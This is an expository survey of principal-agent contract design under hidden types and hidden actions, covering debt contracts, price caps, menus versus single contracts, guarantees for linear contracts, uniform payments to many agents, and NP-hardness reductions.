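In general, the optimal single contract under multiplicative separability pays for only one outcome, which might be one of middling value. A principal might then prefer to destroy some output rather than make the payment, or an agent might secretly borrow money to make its results look better. Contract theorists rule this out with a condition they call free disposal, under which the amount the principal keeps never falls as output rises:

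rⱼ − pⱼ ≥ rₖ − pₖ whenever rⱼ ≥ rₖ.

A second condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property, makes higher output stronger evidence of effort. Action i is more effective than action k if switching from k to i makes a contract that pays more for better outcomes more attractive. The property requires that, for any such pair of actions, the ratio qᵗᵢⱼ/qᵗₖⱼ never falls as outcome j improves.

If both conditions and multiplicative separability hold, Gottlieb and Moreira prove that offering a single debt contract is optimal for the principal. The principal receives the first D of output and the agent receives the rest, so the agent's payment is max(rⱼ − D, 0). A payment encourages effort most when it rewards the best outcomes, because they are the strongest evidence of effort. Free disposal limits how fast the payment can rise with output, and a debt contract starts paying at the highest output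 possible and then raises the payment at that limit. The contract (0, 0, 3) in the first three-action example is a debt contract with D = 4.

A menu of debt contracts would be useless, because every type would choose the one with the smallest D.

When there are only two actions and neither party's share is allowed to fall as output rises, Gottlieb and Moreira replace multiplicative separability with a weaker condition. A single contract is optimal if the types can be ordered so that effort by a higher type improves the distribution of output more and has a lower additional cost. The optimal contract need not be debt in this case.

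### Regulating a firm whose costs are visible

A regulator that can see a firm's final cost faces a similar problem. In Laffont and Tirole's (1986) model, the firm privately knows its innate cost and can reduce it through hidden effort. Suppose the innate cost is either 100 or 110, and each unit of effort reduces cost by one unit. If a firm reports 110 and the regulator asks it to save 15, its final cost must be 95. A firm whose innate cost is 100 can make the same report and reach 95 with only 5 units of effort. Its information rent comes from the 10 units of effort it avoids.

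A firm's report therefore also fixes its effort, so a double deviation is impossible. This is an adverse selection problem, which economists often call "false moral hazard". Laffont and Tirole solve it with a menu of contracts that combine a fixed fee with a share of the costs. More efficient firms choose to bear a larger share in return for a larger fee. Without the fee, the menu could not separate the firms.

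Gottlieb and Moreira change the model so that effort affects the final cost only with some probability and the regulator can't make the firm lose money. Under multiplicative separability, a single contract is again optimal. If free disposal and the monotone likelihood ratio property also hold, that contract is a price cap. The regulator pays the firm a fixed C̄ and lets it keep whatever it saves, but if the cost exceeds C̄, the regulator covers all of it. Medicare pays hospitals in a similar way, with a fixed amount based on what a service should cost.

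This may help to explain why regulators use price caps much more than menus. Another explanation is that a full menu is often not much better than a short one, even in Laffont and Tirole's setting. Gottlieb and Moreira cite a result by Rogerson that two simple contracts capture 75% of the surplus when firms' costs are uniformly distributed and the cost of effort is quadratic.

### Two actions and at most two contracts

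When types differ only in their costs, the principal never needs more contracts than there are actions, however many types there are. Suppose two types take the same action under different contracts. Since the two types produce the same outcome probabilities, each would switch to the other's contract if it paid more on average. Both contracts must therefore pay the same on average, and the principal can give both types the same one.

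Kwon (2017), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard with Multidimensional Types*, studies the case of two actions. A type consists of two private costs, one for each action, and the principal never needs more than two contracts. Kwon shows that the action a type takes depends only on the cost of action 1 minus the cost of action 2. Types take action 1 if this difference is below some cutoff and action 2 if it is above it.

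The principal can find the best menu in three steps. It first chooses the cutoff, or decides to give every type the same contract. Then it chooses how much expected utility the payments should provide for each action. The difference between the two amounts must lie between the cost differences of the types on either side of the cutoff. Finally, it finds the cheapest pair of contracts that provide these amounts, such that neither contract provides more for the other contract's action than that contract does.

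These results hold without limited liability and cover risk-averse agents, but they require common outcome probabilities. In Gottlieb and Moreira's counterexample, which has only two actions, each type produces different outcomes and needs its own contract.

### Pricing actions without limited liability

If the principal can also fine the agent, a single contract may be enough even with many actions. Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) prove this when types differ only in a number that multiplies the cost of every action and the table of outcome probabilities has rank n, the number of actions. This rank condition means that no action's probabilities are a weighted sum (possibly with negative weights) of the others', so there must be at least as many outcomes as actions.

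With full rank, for any n numbers y₁, …, yₙ, the principal can find a contract that pays exactly yᵢ on average for each action i. It can therefore set a price for every action, almost as if it could see what the agent does. In the first three-action example, the actions cost 0, 1 and 2, and under limited liability the principal had to pay 2.5 on average to induce action 3. The contract (0, −0.5, 2.5) pays exactly the cost of each action on average, so the agent is willing to take action 3 and the principal earns the full welfare of 4 instead of 3.5. The fine of 0.5 for the middle outcome makes this possible because action 2 leads to that outcome three times as often as action 3 does.

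This leaves only a screening problem, in which the principal chooses the prices and each type picks its preferred action. Castiglioni and colleagues solve it in polynomial time and show that no menu can do better, even if its items are lotteries over contracts.

The principal still has to pay information rents. When a second type had double the original costs, the best single contract was (0, 0.5, 3.5), with a profit of 2.5. This contract pays 0, 2 and 3 on average for the three actions, which are also the best prices when fines are allowed. Limited liability therefore does not reduce the principal's profit in that example, and no menu could earn more than 2.5.

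Castiglioni and colleagues argue that full rank is easier to satisfy than multiplicative separability, but giving up limited liability is a large concession in practice. Their proof uses both assumptions, and they leave open whether either would be enough alone.

### Decoupling the two problems

When an agent dislikes risk, as many do, the principal can't price actions without considering how much risk each contract imposes. Chade and Swinkels (2021) propose a method for this case, which they call decoupling, in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*. Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024) develop it further in the published version.

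In the model, an agent of type t who exerts effort a and receives a wage w has utility u(w) − c(a, t). Type and effort are continuous, and higher types have lower total and marginal costs of effort. The principal sees a signal x that depends on effort but not directly on type. The principal earns B(a) minus the wage. The agent can get utility ū elsewhere.

The first step treats the type as known. For each type t, effort a and utility level U, the principal finds the cheapest contract that gives the agent U and makes small changes in effort unprofitable. The solution has a standard form:

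1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ l(x),

where l(x) is the proportional rise in the likelihood of signal x when effort increases slightly. The constants λ and μ set the level of pay and the strength of the incentive. The result of this step is a cost function C(a, U, t).

The second step treats the action as if it were visible and uses C as the cost of hiring. The principal chooses an effort a(t) and a utility U(t) for each type to maximise the average of

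B(a(t)) − C(a(t), U(t), t),

subject to U(t) ≥ ū and U′(t) = −∂c(a(t), t)/∂t. The last condition says that utility must rise with type exactly as fast as a slightly better type's cost advantage. It makes small lies about the type unprofitable.

In the third step, the principal goes back to the first problem and gives each type the contract that corresponds to its a(t) and U(t).

So far the procedure accounts only for small deviations in effort or type. The agent might still gain from a larger double deviation, so the principal has to check the menu. Chade and Swinkels show that the menu rules out such deviations if the marginal cost of effort, at the effort each type is asked to make, rises with the type. Since each contract's marginal reward for effort equals this marginal cost, the condition requires better types to have stronger incentives.

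A two-type example shows why it isn't enough for effort itself to rise with ability. Let effort a be the probability of success, at a cost of a²/2 for the less able type and a²/4 for the more able one. Suppose the principal wants efforts of 0.3 and 0.5. The marginal costs are then 0.3 and 0.25, so the more able type must get the smaller bonus (measured in utility). The smaller bonus lowers the more able type's utility by 0.0275, even after it adjusts its effort, so its contract must include a fixed payment worth at least that much more. But the smaller bonus lowers the less able type's utility by only about 0.014, so it would take this contract too. If the principal instead wants an effort of 0.7 from the more able type, that type's bonus is 0.35. The larger bonus is worth more to the more able type than to the less able one, so with a suitable reduction in the fixed payment that comes with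 it, each type chooses its own contract.

When the signal's probabilities change linearly with effort, as they can with two outcomes, the test is necessary as well as sufficient. If the menu fails it, the principal can add the test as a constraint in the second step and solve that step again. Some neighbouring types then receive equally strong incentives. Outside the linear case, a menu that fails the test may still be safe. This holds, for example, if a better type's pay, plotted against the signal, crosses a less able type's pay only once and from below. Chade and Swinkels also prove that decoupling works whenever the agent's outside option ū is high enough.

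The published version includes an algorithm that computes the decoupled menu and then checks whether it is valid. Castro-Pires and colleagues implemented it numerically. The check matters in practice because the principal can't assume in advance that the method will work.

When the two problems can be separated, familiar results about hidden actions and hidden types still hold. Every type except the least able earns a rent, and every type except the most able works less than is efficient. Hidden actions and hidden types usually both reduce effort, although in insurance they can have opposite effects. Under the conditions that guarantee separation, the principal gains nothing from using lotteries over contracts.

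Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, handle double deviations more directly. Their mechanism also specifies what an agent should do after misreporting its type, which lets them describe exactly which arrangements are incentive compatible when the agent can choose hidden actions flexibly.

### Why menus can still be worth so much

These results are consistent with the existence of problems in which a menu earns many times as much as any single contract. Laffont and Tirole's model and decoupling both produce menus, so they don't imply that one contract is enough. The results that do imply this exclude the features those problems depend on.

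The three-type problem where the advantage grows with n violates multiplicative separability because a worthless outcome tracks the cost of type 1's useful actions, while type 2 produces the same outcome without effort. The problem where the advantage grows with log T also violates it, because each type has its own signal. Castiglioni and colleagues' construction for types that differ only in their cost per unit of effort has n actions but only (n + 3)/2 outcomes, so it can't have full rank with five or more actions. It also relies on limited liability.

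The two-outcome result holds for every cost and probability, but compares only contracts that depend on success or failure. Guruganesh and colleagues show the value of other information by adding two outcomes, worth nothing to the principal, to any task. One of them occurs only when a type takes its best action, with a probability proportional to that action's cost. A single contract that pays only for this outcome earns the principal the full welfare, while linear contracts earn no more than before.

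The menu would also lose its advantage in the task with signals A and B if the principal recorded only whether the valuable outcome occurred.

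## What a fixed share of the reward guarantees

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the outcome's value, regardless of any other signal. The principal chooses only α and does not have to estimate how likely each outcome is, because for a given α the agent's choice and the principal's profit depend only on each action's cost and expected reward. Using such a simple contract can greatly reduce the principal's profit, and for most comparisons researchers now know the size of the loss up to a constant factor.

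### Finding the best share

Let Rᵗᵢ be the expected reward when type t takes action i. Under a share of α, type t gets

Uₜ(α) = maxᵢ (α Rᵗᵢ − cᵗᵢ).

The agent's expected utility from each action is a straight line in α whose slope is the action's expected reward. The agent picks the action with the highest line, so Uₜ is a convex curve with at most n straight pieces. As α rises, the agent moves to steeper lines, which belong to actions with higher rewards and higher costs. Dütting and colleagues point out that each move up to α = 1 also raises reward minus cost. But a larger α leaves the principal a smaller fraction of the reward.

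Now average these curves over the types, weighting each by its probability μₜ, and call the result U. It is also convex and piecewise linear. Its slope at α is the average expected reward from the actions that the types take at that share. The principal keeps 1 − α of this reward, so

profit(α) = (1 − α) × (slope of U at α).

Between two consecutive breakpoints, no type changes its action, so the principal's profit falls linearly as α rises. The best share is therefore either 0 or a breakpoint. Each type has at most n − 1 breakpoints, so the principal needs to check at most (n − 1)T + 1 shares. With 20 types and three actions, that is at most 41 shares, whereas the search for the best single contract involved about 3.5 billion linear programs.

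For the equal mixture of the original type and the double-cost type, the check is short.

| Share α | Original type's expected reward | Double-cost type's expected reward | Slope of U | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

At α = 1 the agent keeps the whole reward and takes the action with the largest reward minus cost, so U(1) on the same curve equals welfare, which is 3 in this example. If the profit is low at every share, U must stay nearly flat until α is close to 1, which leaves only a short interval in which it can rise. The guarantees for linear contracts are all precise versions of this observation.

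### One type

Let α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ … be the breakpoints, and let wᵢ be the amount by which the slope of U jumps at αᵢ. (If a free action already produces some reward, 0 counts as a breakpoint too.) A jump of wᵢ at αᵢ adds wᵢ(1 − αᵢ) to the height of the curve at α = 1, so

welfare = Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − αᵢ).

The profit at αᵢ is Wᵢ(1 − αᵢ), where Wᵢ = w₁ + … + wᵢ is the slope accumulated so far. Since Wᵢ is at least wᵢ, each term wᵢ(1 − αᵢ) in the sum is at most the profit at that breakpoint, and so at most P, the profit of the best linear contract. With one type there are at most n terms, so P is at least welfare divided by n.

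In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) proved that when the agent has n actions, the best linear contract earns at least 1/n of what the optimal contract earns, and that this bound is tight. Linear contracts are far from optimal only when the agent has many actions and both their expected rewards and their costs vary enormously. Other simple contracts can do almost as badly. Even the best contract whose payments never fall as the reward rises can earn only 1/(n − 1) of the optimum.

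### Where the logarithm comes from

With T types, the sum for welfare has up to (n − 1)T + 1 terms, so the same argument gives a factor of about nT. Guruganesh and colleagues reduced this to O(n log T), assuming that all types have the same costs and are equally likely. A slightly simplified version of their argument compares wᵢ with Wᵢ more carefully.

When the actions are ordered by cost, moving from one action to the next costs every type the same extra amount δ, but it increases some types' expected rewards more than others'. If the agent receives a share α of the reward, a type whose expected reward rises by x takes the step once α reaches δ/x. Types with a larger x therefore take the step at a smaller α.

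When the k-th type takes the step, k − 1 types have already taken it, and each of them raised the slope of U by at least as much. The accumulated slope W is therefore at least k times the k-th type's own jump w. This gives

w(1 − α) ≤ W(1 − α)/k ≤ P/k.

So the first type to take the step adds at most P to welfare, the second at most P/2, and the last at most P/T. Adding these up over the n − 1 steps, and allowing another P for rewards that the agents produce for free, gives

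welfare ≤ P × [1 + (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)].

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like the natural logarithm of T. With 10 actions and 1,000 types, the factor in square brackets is about 68, compared with 9,001 from the cruder argument.

The argument assumes that every type takes every action at some share of the reward. If a type wouldn't take an action at any share, we can raise that action's expected reward until the type is just willing to take it. This changes neither welfare nor the profit of the best linear contract.

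The logarithm comes entirely from repeated cost gaps. A gap that occurs m times contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m to the factor, whether it recurs across types or within one type. Guruganesh and colleagues state this as a corollary in which each distinct gap contributes log m, which needs a small correction because a gap that occurs once should contribute 1, but log 1 is 0.

Evenly spaced costs are the best case. If each action takes one more hour than the last and every hour costs the agent the same, all (n − 1)T gaps are equal. The factor is then of order log(nT). For 10 actions and 1,000 types, it falls from 68 to about 11.

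### A problem that reaches the bound

*Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions, working and idling. Working has a cost of 1 for every type, and type t's work has an expected reward of 1 + 1/t. Type t's work therefore creates welfare of 1/t, and type t works only if its share of the reward is at least t/(t + 1). The table shows the totals over the types that work.

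| Share α | Types that work | Total expected reward | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| 3/4 | 1 to 3 | 4.83 | 1.21 |
| 4/5 | 1 to 4 | 6.08 | 1.22 |

To attract one more type, the principal has to raise the share paid to every type already working, and the increase costs nearly as much as the new type brings in. Total profit never exceeds 1.22, however many types there are. With T types, total welfare is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is 2.08 for four types and 7.49 for 1,000. If the only outcomes are success and failure, a menu of contracts can't do better.

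To cover more actions, Guruganesh and colleagues chain n steps of this kind. Each step costs λ times as much as the one before, where λ is very large, but still creates welfare of only 1/t for type t (after rescaling). For type t to take step i, the principal can keep only about 1/(tλⁱ) of the reward. At that share, t types take the step and each produces about λⁱ, far more than all the earlier steps produce. The total profit is therefore about 1, whichever step and type the principal targets, while total welfare is n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). With a single type, the same construction shows that the loss can grow in proportion to n.

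### When costs or probabilities differ

Guruganesh and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the proof of the logarithmic factor fails if either assumption is dropped, leaving only a factor of O(nT). If types have different costs, the same gap may never occur twice. If some types are rarer than others, many rare types may take a step before a common one does, yet together add little to the slope.

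When types have unequal probabilities, splitting the common ones into copies can sometimes help. For example, a type with probability 0.3 becomes three identical types with probability 0.1 each. The logarithmic guarantee then holds with the number of copies in place of T. But if the rarest type has probability 2^(−T), there must be at least 2^T copies, and the logarithm of that number is again proportional to T.

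For unequal costs, the worst-case factor is exactly of order nT. Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) prove this by converting between problems with many types and problems with one. Welfare and the profit of a linear contract both depend only on the curve U, and the average curve of T types is also the curve of a single type with (n − 1)T + 1 actions. A one-type problem with that many actions can also be split into T types with n actions each, so the factor of n for one type becomes a factor of order nT for T types.

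Castiglioni and colleagues showed in 2021 that the loss can grow in proportion to T even when each type can only work or idle. In their example, type k works at a cost of 2^(−k) × (1 − 2^(−k)) and always produces its own outcome, worth 2^(−k). Its work therefore creates welfare of 4^(−k). The probability of type k is proportional to 4^k, so every type contributes the same amount to average welfare, defined here as one unit.

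A nonlinear contract can earn all T units, because each outcome reveals the type and the principal can set the payment for that outcome equal to the type's cost. Under a linear contract, type k works only if the principal keeps at most 2^(−k) of the reward. To get types 1 to K to work, the principal can therefore keep at most 2^(−K). Its profit from type k, in units, is then

4^k × 2^(−K) × 2^(−k) = 2^(k−K).

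The principal earns 1 unit from type K, 1/2 from the type before it, 1/4 from the one before that, and so on. These earnings always total less than 2, so the best linear contract earns less than 2/T of the optimum.

With ten types, the optimal contract earns just over five times as much as the best linear contract. But it earns only about 0.000007, while the most valuable outcome is worth 1/2. Each additional type cuts the optimal profit to about a quarter of what it was.

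### A constant factor for a tiny extra loss

Castiglioni and colleagues therefore allow a small additive loss as well. Suppose that all rewards are between 0 and 1, and choose any ρ of at least 2. The principal considers only the shares 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on up to 1 − 2^(−I), where I is ρ/2 rounded down. At least one of these shares earns

OPT/ρ − 2^(1−ρ/2)

or more, where OPT is the profit of the optimal single contract. This holds for any number of types and actions, and for any costs and type probabilities.

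A short proof uses the curve U. Let αᵢ = 1 − 2^(−i), let Sᵢ be the slope of U at αᵢ, and let Pᵢ = 2^(−i) × Sᵢ be the profit at αᵢ.

1. The interval from αᵢ₋₁ to αᵢ has length 2^(−i). Since U is convex, its slope on this interval is at most Sᵢ, so it rises by at most 2^(−i) × Sᵢ, which is exactly Pᵢ.
2. U starts at 0, so its height at the last of these shares is at most P₁ + … + P_I.
3. From there to α = 1, a distance of 2^(−I), the slope is at most 1 because no reward exceeds 1. The curve therefore rises by at most another 2^(−I).

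Since U(1) is welfare,

welfare ≤ P₁ + … + P_I + 2^(−I),

and the best of the I shares earns at least (welfare − 2^(−I))/I. This implies the guarantee above, with welfare in place of OPT, so it also holds against the best menu and the type-aware optimum.

For ρ = 50, the principal tries 25 shares and the extra loss is 2^(−24), or about 0.00000006. If the largest possible reward is $1 million, that is six cents.

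For everyday problems, the inequality in the proof is more informative than the published formula. If the optimum is 0.6, the formula guarantees at most about 0.03, whatever ρ the principal picks. The inequality shows that one of the shares 1/2 and 3/4 earns at least (0.6 − 0.25)/2 = 0.175. The published proof loses a factor of 2 when it compares the agent's actions one by one.

The extra loss can't shrink much faster than this. For every ρ, Castiglioni and colleagues construct a problem with a single type in which no linear contract earns as much as OPT/ρ − 2^(−4ρ−2). The agent has about 4ρ actions, which succeed with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, at costs that nearly use up the reward. The first action can also lead to a worthless outcome that no other action produces. An optimal contract pays the agent for that outcome, but a linear contract can't, because it pays only a share of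 the reward. With 20 such actions, the optimal contract earns only about 0.000005, though this is 10.5 times as much as the best linear contract earns.

Unless P equals NP, no contract computable in polynomial time improves on these guarantees in general. Linear contracts can do much better on some classes of problems. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) proves that they achieve constant-factor approximations, with no extra loss, when the principal is sufficiently uncertain about the agent's cost.

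### How far apart the benchmarks can be

These results also limit how much the principal can gain from using more complicated contracts or from seeing the agent's type. The table shows the largest possible ratio of each row's benchmark to each column's, up to constant factors. It assumes that all types have the same costs and are equally likely.

| | Type-aware optimum | Best menu | Best single contract | Best linear contract |
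|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Welfare** | n | n log T | n log T | n log T |
| **Type-aware optimum** | | n log T | n log T | n log T |
| **Best menu** | | | between max(n, log T) and n log T | n log T |
| **Best single contract** | | | | n log T |

Welfare is the highest benchmark and the best linear contract is the lowest, so the O(n log T) guarantee applies to every pair of benchmarks. The type-aware optimum is closer to welfare because a principal who sees the type can offer each type its own linear contract and earn at least 1/n of that type's welfare.

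Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) modified the problem with n steps to show that the other gaps of n log T occur. That problem has two outcomes, so its best menu earns no more than its best linear contract, and welfare exceeds both by a factor of order n log T. Adding the cost-tracking outcome described earlier produces the same gap between single and linear contracts.

Showing the gap between the type-aware optimum and the best menu requires a different addition to the construction. Each type produces a new worthless outcome with a small probability ε, but only when it takes its best action. A principal that sees the type can use this outcome to pay exactly that type's cost. An extra type produces the same outcome half the time without any effort. A principal that can't see the type would lose too much on this extra type if it paid a large amount for the outcome. If ε is small enough, any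 payment it can afford has almost no effect on the other types' actions.

Only the entry comparing menus with single contracts remains open. The 2023 constructions behind its lower bound use unequal type probabilities, but Guruganesh and colleagues state that the proofs can be adapted to this table's assumptions. If costs differ across types, nT replaces n log T throughout.

### The same payment for many agents

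A principal may also use a single contract when it knows everyone's type. In the model of Brüstle and colleagues, a principal employs T agents. Agent i can work at a cost of cᵢ and then succeeds with probability qᵢ, and each success is worth 1. The principal knows all the costs and probabilities and sees who succeeded, so it could pay agent i cᵢ/qᵢ for a success and keep the entire welfare. But if two agents each succeed half the time, one at a cost of 0.1 and the other at a cost of 0.01, the principal would pay them 0.2 and 0.02 for the same result. The second agent might well find this unfair.

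Suppose instead that the principal pays every successful agent the same amount w. Agent i then works if w is at least cᵢ/qᵢ, whatever the others do. If we number the agents in order of cᵢ/qᵢ, the best uniform payment earns

max over k of (1 − cₖ/qₖ)(q₁ + … + qₖ).

This is the same breakpoint formula as for linear contracts. With two actions and two outcomes, a principal who offers T agents a uniform payment earns exactly T times as much as from offering the same contract to one agent whose type is equally likely to be any of the T. The principal pays the same average rent per agent whether it cannot tell the agents apart or chooses to treat them alike.

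Results therefore carry over in both directions. If all agents have the same cost, or all have the same success probability, the best uniform payment earns at least a share of order 1/log T of the welfare. Brüstle and colleagues add a guarantee for cases where both differ. Let Q be the highest success probability divided by the lowest. The loss is then at most a factor of

min{T, 1 + ln(QT)}.

As before, the proof compares a jump in the slope with the total slope accumulated so far. Agent i contributes at most P × qᵢ/(q₁ + … + qᵢ) to welfare, and the sum of these fractions grows only logarithmically unless the success probabilities are spread out exponentially. With 100 agents whose success probabilities differ by at most a factor of ten, the principal earns at least an eighth of the welfare. For a single agent with a hidden type, unequal costs therefore reduce the principal's share of welfare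 only to a limited extent if the types are equally likely and have similar success probabilities.

A simpler guarantee holds when no agent's cost exceeds half of the expected reward from its work. If the principal pays half of the reward for each success, every agent works and the principal earns at least half of the welfare.

The equivalence does not extend to contracts whose payment depends on how many agents succeed, because each agent then has to predict what the others will do. Suppose agent A succeeds with probability 0.02 at a cost of 0.01, and agent B with probability 0.99 at a cost of 0.495. The principal pays 1/2 for a success, but only if the other agent fails. If B works, A has almost no chance of being paid and stays idle. If A works, the small chance that A succeeds is enough to make working unprofitable for B. Both outcomes are stable, and the principal earns 0.495 when B works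 and 0.01 when A works. Under a uniform payment, the outcome is always unique.

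## Why the best contract is hard to compute, and when it is not

The best linear contract is easy to find, but for other contracts the only method so far has been to solve a linear program for each of the n^T assignments of actions to types. A faster method might exist, so computer scientists use reductions to show that the problem itself is hard. They start from a problem already proved NP-hard, translate every instance of it into a contract problem, and show that a good enough contract would reveal the answer to the original instance. A fast algorithm for finding such contracts would then solve the NP-hard problem too, and P would equal NP.

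These hardness results assume only that P differs from NP. They do not rely on any stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Each reduction below starts from a graph, which is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Two vertices joined by an edge are neighbours.

### Paying for as few outcomes as possible

Suppose a town wants every district either to have a fire station or to border a district that has one. A set of districts where stations would achieve this is called a dominating set. Finding the smallest dominating set is NP-hard, even if no district borders more than three others.

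Guruganesh and colleagues turn a graph of this kind with N vertices into a contract problem with 2N equally likely types, five actions and N + 1 outcomes. Each vertex has its own outcome, worth 1 to the principal, and the remaining outcome is worth nothing. Each vertex also has two types, a worker and a collector. The worker can produce the outcome of its own vertex or of any neighbour at a cost of 1/2, or idle at no cost and produce the worthless outcome. The collector produces its own vertex's outcome at no cost. Each type's action fully determines the outcome, so only the type is random.

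If the principal pays 1/2 for a vertex's outcome, the worker at that vertex and the workers at all neighbouring vertices become willing to work. But the vertex's collector also receives the payment, for something it would have done anyway. The principal therefore wants to pay for few outcomes while making sure every worker can produce at least one of them, which means choosing a small dominating set of vertices.

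Let S be the dominating set and |S| its size. The principal earns 1/2 from each of the N workers. It earns 1/2 from a collector whose vertex is in S and 1 from any other collector. Averaged over the 2N types, its profit is

(N/2 + N − |S|/2) / 2N = 3/4 − |S|/(4N).

The smallest interesting case is a path of three vertices, in which the middle vertex is a neighbour of both ends.

| Outcomes for which the principal pays 1/2 | Total from the workers | Total from the collectors | Average profit |
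|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1/2 |
| One end | 1 | 2.5 | 7/12 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2/3 |
| Both ends | 1.5 | 2 | 7/12 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

Paying for the middle vertex alone is best, because all three workers can produce its outcome and only one collector benefits.

The reduction works only if no contract earns more than the one based on the smallest dominating set. Payments other than 0 and 1/2 waste money, since no worker will work for less than 1/2 and more than 1/2 is unnecessary. The principal also gains nothing by leaving a worker idle, because paying for the outcome of that worker's own vertex would earn the principal 1/2 more from the worker and lose it 1/2 on the collector. A menu of contracts doesn't help either, because a collector will take any contract on the menu that pays for the collector's outcome.

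It is also NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose smallest dominating set has at most about 0.2872N vertices from graphs where it has at least about 0.2879N. In the corresponding contract problems, the best profit is either at least 0.67820 or at most 0.67802. An algorithm that always found a contract earning at least 99.98% of the best profit could tell the two cases apart, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

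This does not rule out good approximations. A vertex covers at most itself and three neighbours, so a dominating set has at least N/4 vertices and the profit cannot exceed 11/16. A linear contract with α = 1/2 pays for every outcome and earns 1/2, which is at least 8/11 of the optimum.

### Paying one type without tempting another

Castiglioni and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in other problems, efficient algorithms can't come close to the best single contract. Their proof starts from independent sets, sets of vertices in a graph that include no two neighbours. For example, a host who wants to invite as many people as possible, but no two who have quarrelled, is looking for a large independent set.

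The size of a graph's largest independent set is hard even to approximate. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell N-vertex graphs that have an independent set of at least N^(1−ε) vertices from those in which every independent set has fewer than N^ε vertices. With 10,000 vertices and ε = 1/4, for example, these thresholds are 1,000 and 10.

The contract problem has one type for each vertex, and all T types are equally likely. Each type has its own valuable outcome, worth 1, and its own signal, worth 0. The type's main action produces each of these half the time. This action costs slightly less than 1/2 and creates welfare of T × 2^(−T−1), or T units if we call 2^(−T−1) one unit.

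The type also has many cheaper actions, arranged in chains. Each action in a chain succeeds half as often as the one before, costs about half as much, and creates one unit less welfare. If the principal pays only for success, it earns at most 2 units, because it has to give the agent nearly the whole reward to keep the agent from choosing an action further down a chain. To earn more, the principal must use the signals.

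Type v has one chain for each vertex u, and the chain's actions produce signals only if u is a neighbour of v. The table compares the main action with the first action in a chain.

| Type v's action | Cost | Chance of v's valuable outcome | Chance of v's signal | Chance of u's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main action | about 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First action in the chain for a neighbour u | about 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
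| First action in any other chain | about 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the principal pays for v's signal but not for u's. For type v, the main action then brings a payment three times as often as the first action in u's chain and costs only twice as much, so type v will take it even if the principal keeps a good part of the welfare. But if the principal pays the same amount for u's signal too, the first action in u's chain brings a payment with probability 1/3. Its expected payment is then two thirds of the main action's, at half the cost.

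A short calculation shows how much this hurts the principal. Take two neighbours, and let u be the one whose signal pays at least as much as the other's. Let x be the payment for v's valuable outcome and y the payment for v's signal. Type v's main action costs 1/4 minus one unit more than the first action in u's chain. For type v to prefer it, the extra payment must cover this difference:

(x + y)/2 − (x/4 + y/3) ≥ 1/4 − 1 unit.

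The left-hand side is x/4 + y/6, which is at most (x + y)/4. The expected payment for the main action, (x + y)/2, must therefore be at least 1/2 − 2 units. Since the expected reward is 1/2, the principal earns at most 2 units from type v.

The types from which the principal earns more than 2 units therefore form an independent set. Conversely, if the graph has a large independent set, the principal can pay slightly less than 1 for the signal of each type in it. The principal then earns T/2 units from each of these types and can set the other payments to break even on the rest.

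With 10,000 types and ε = 1/4, the principal can earn an average of 500 units if the graph has an independent set of 1,000 vertices, but at most 12 if no independent set has more than 10. An algorithm that guaranteed a fortieth of the optimum could therefore be used to distinguish the two kinds of graph. Castiglioni and colleagues let the number of types, T, grow and ε shrink, and conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of order T^(1−ε), for any ε > 0, unless P equals NP.

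Linear contracts come close to this limit, so an efficient algorithm can't guarantee much more than they do, measured by the number of types alone. In the problems just described, a linear contract with α = 1/2 earns 2 units from every type, while no contract can earn more than T units on average, so the linear contract is within a factor of T/2 of the best. More generally, the principal can find a good linear contract for each type separately and offer everyone the one that earns the most overall. If each contract captures a constant fraction of its own type's welfare, the result is within a factor of order T of the best. This condition can fail when types have many actions whose rewards and costs both vary enormously, and the factor can then also grow with n.

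### Allowing a small extra loss

The profits in that reduction are extremely small. With 100 types, even the full welfare is less than 10^(−28), so an algorithm that may lose a tiny extra amount could offer no payments and still meet its guarantee. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the mixed guarantee of OPT/ρ minus a small loss is hard to achieve.

Castiglioni and colleagues cover that case using a problem called label cover. The task is to give every vertex of a graph a label from a fixed list, and each edge has a rule that allows only some pairs of labels at its two ends. It is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some labelling satisfies every rule from the case where no labelling satisfies more than a small fraction of them. This remains true when the list of labels is short, although the list must get longer as the fraction gets smaller.

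In the contract problem, each edge is a type, and each combination of a vertex and a label is a worthless outcome. Each type has a main action for every pair of labels its edge's rule allows. This action succeeds half the time and otherwise produces one of the two matching vertex-label outcomes. For every pair the rule forbids, the type has a chain of cheaper actions.

A contract then amounts to a labelling in which each vertex gets the label with the highest payment. If the labels at the two ends of an edge break its rule, that type has a chain for this pair. The chain's first action costs about half as much as a main action and earns at least half the payment. As before, the principal has to give up nearly all the welfare to make the type prefer a main action. If the labels satisfy the rule, no chain produces both paid outcomes, and the principal can keep a reasonable share of the welfare.

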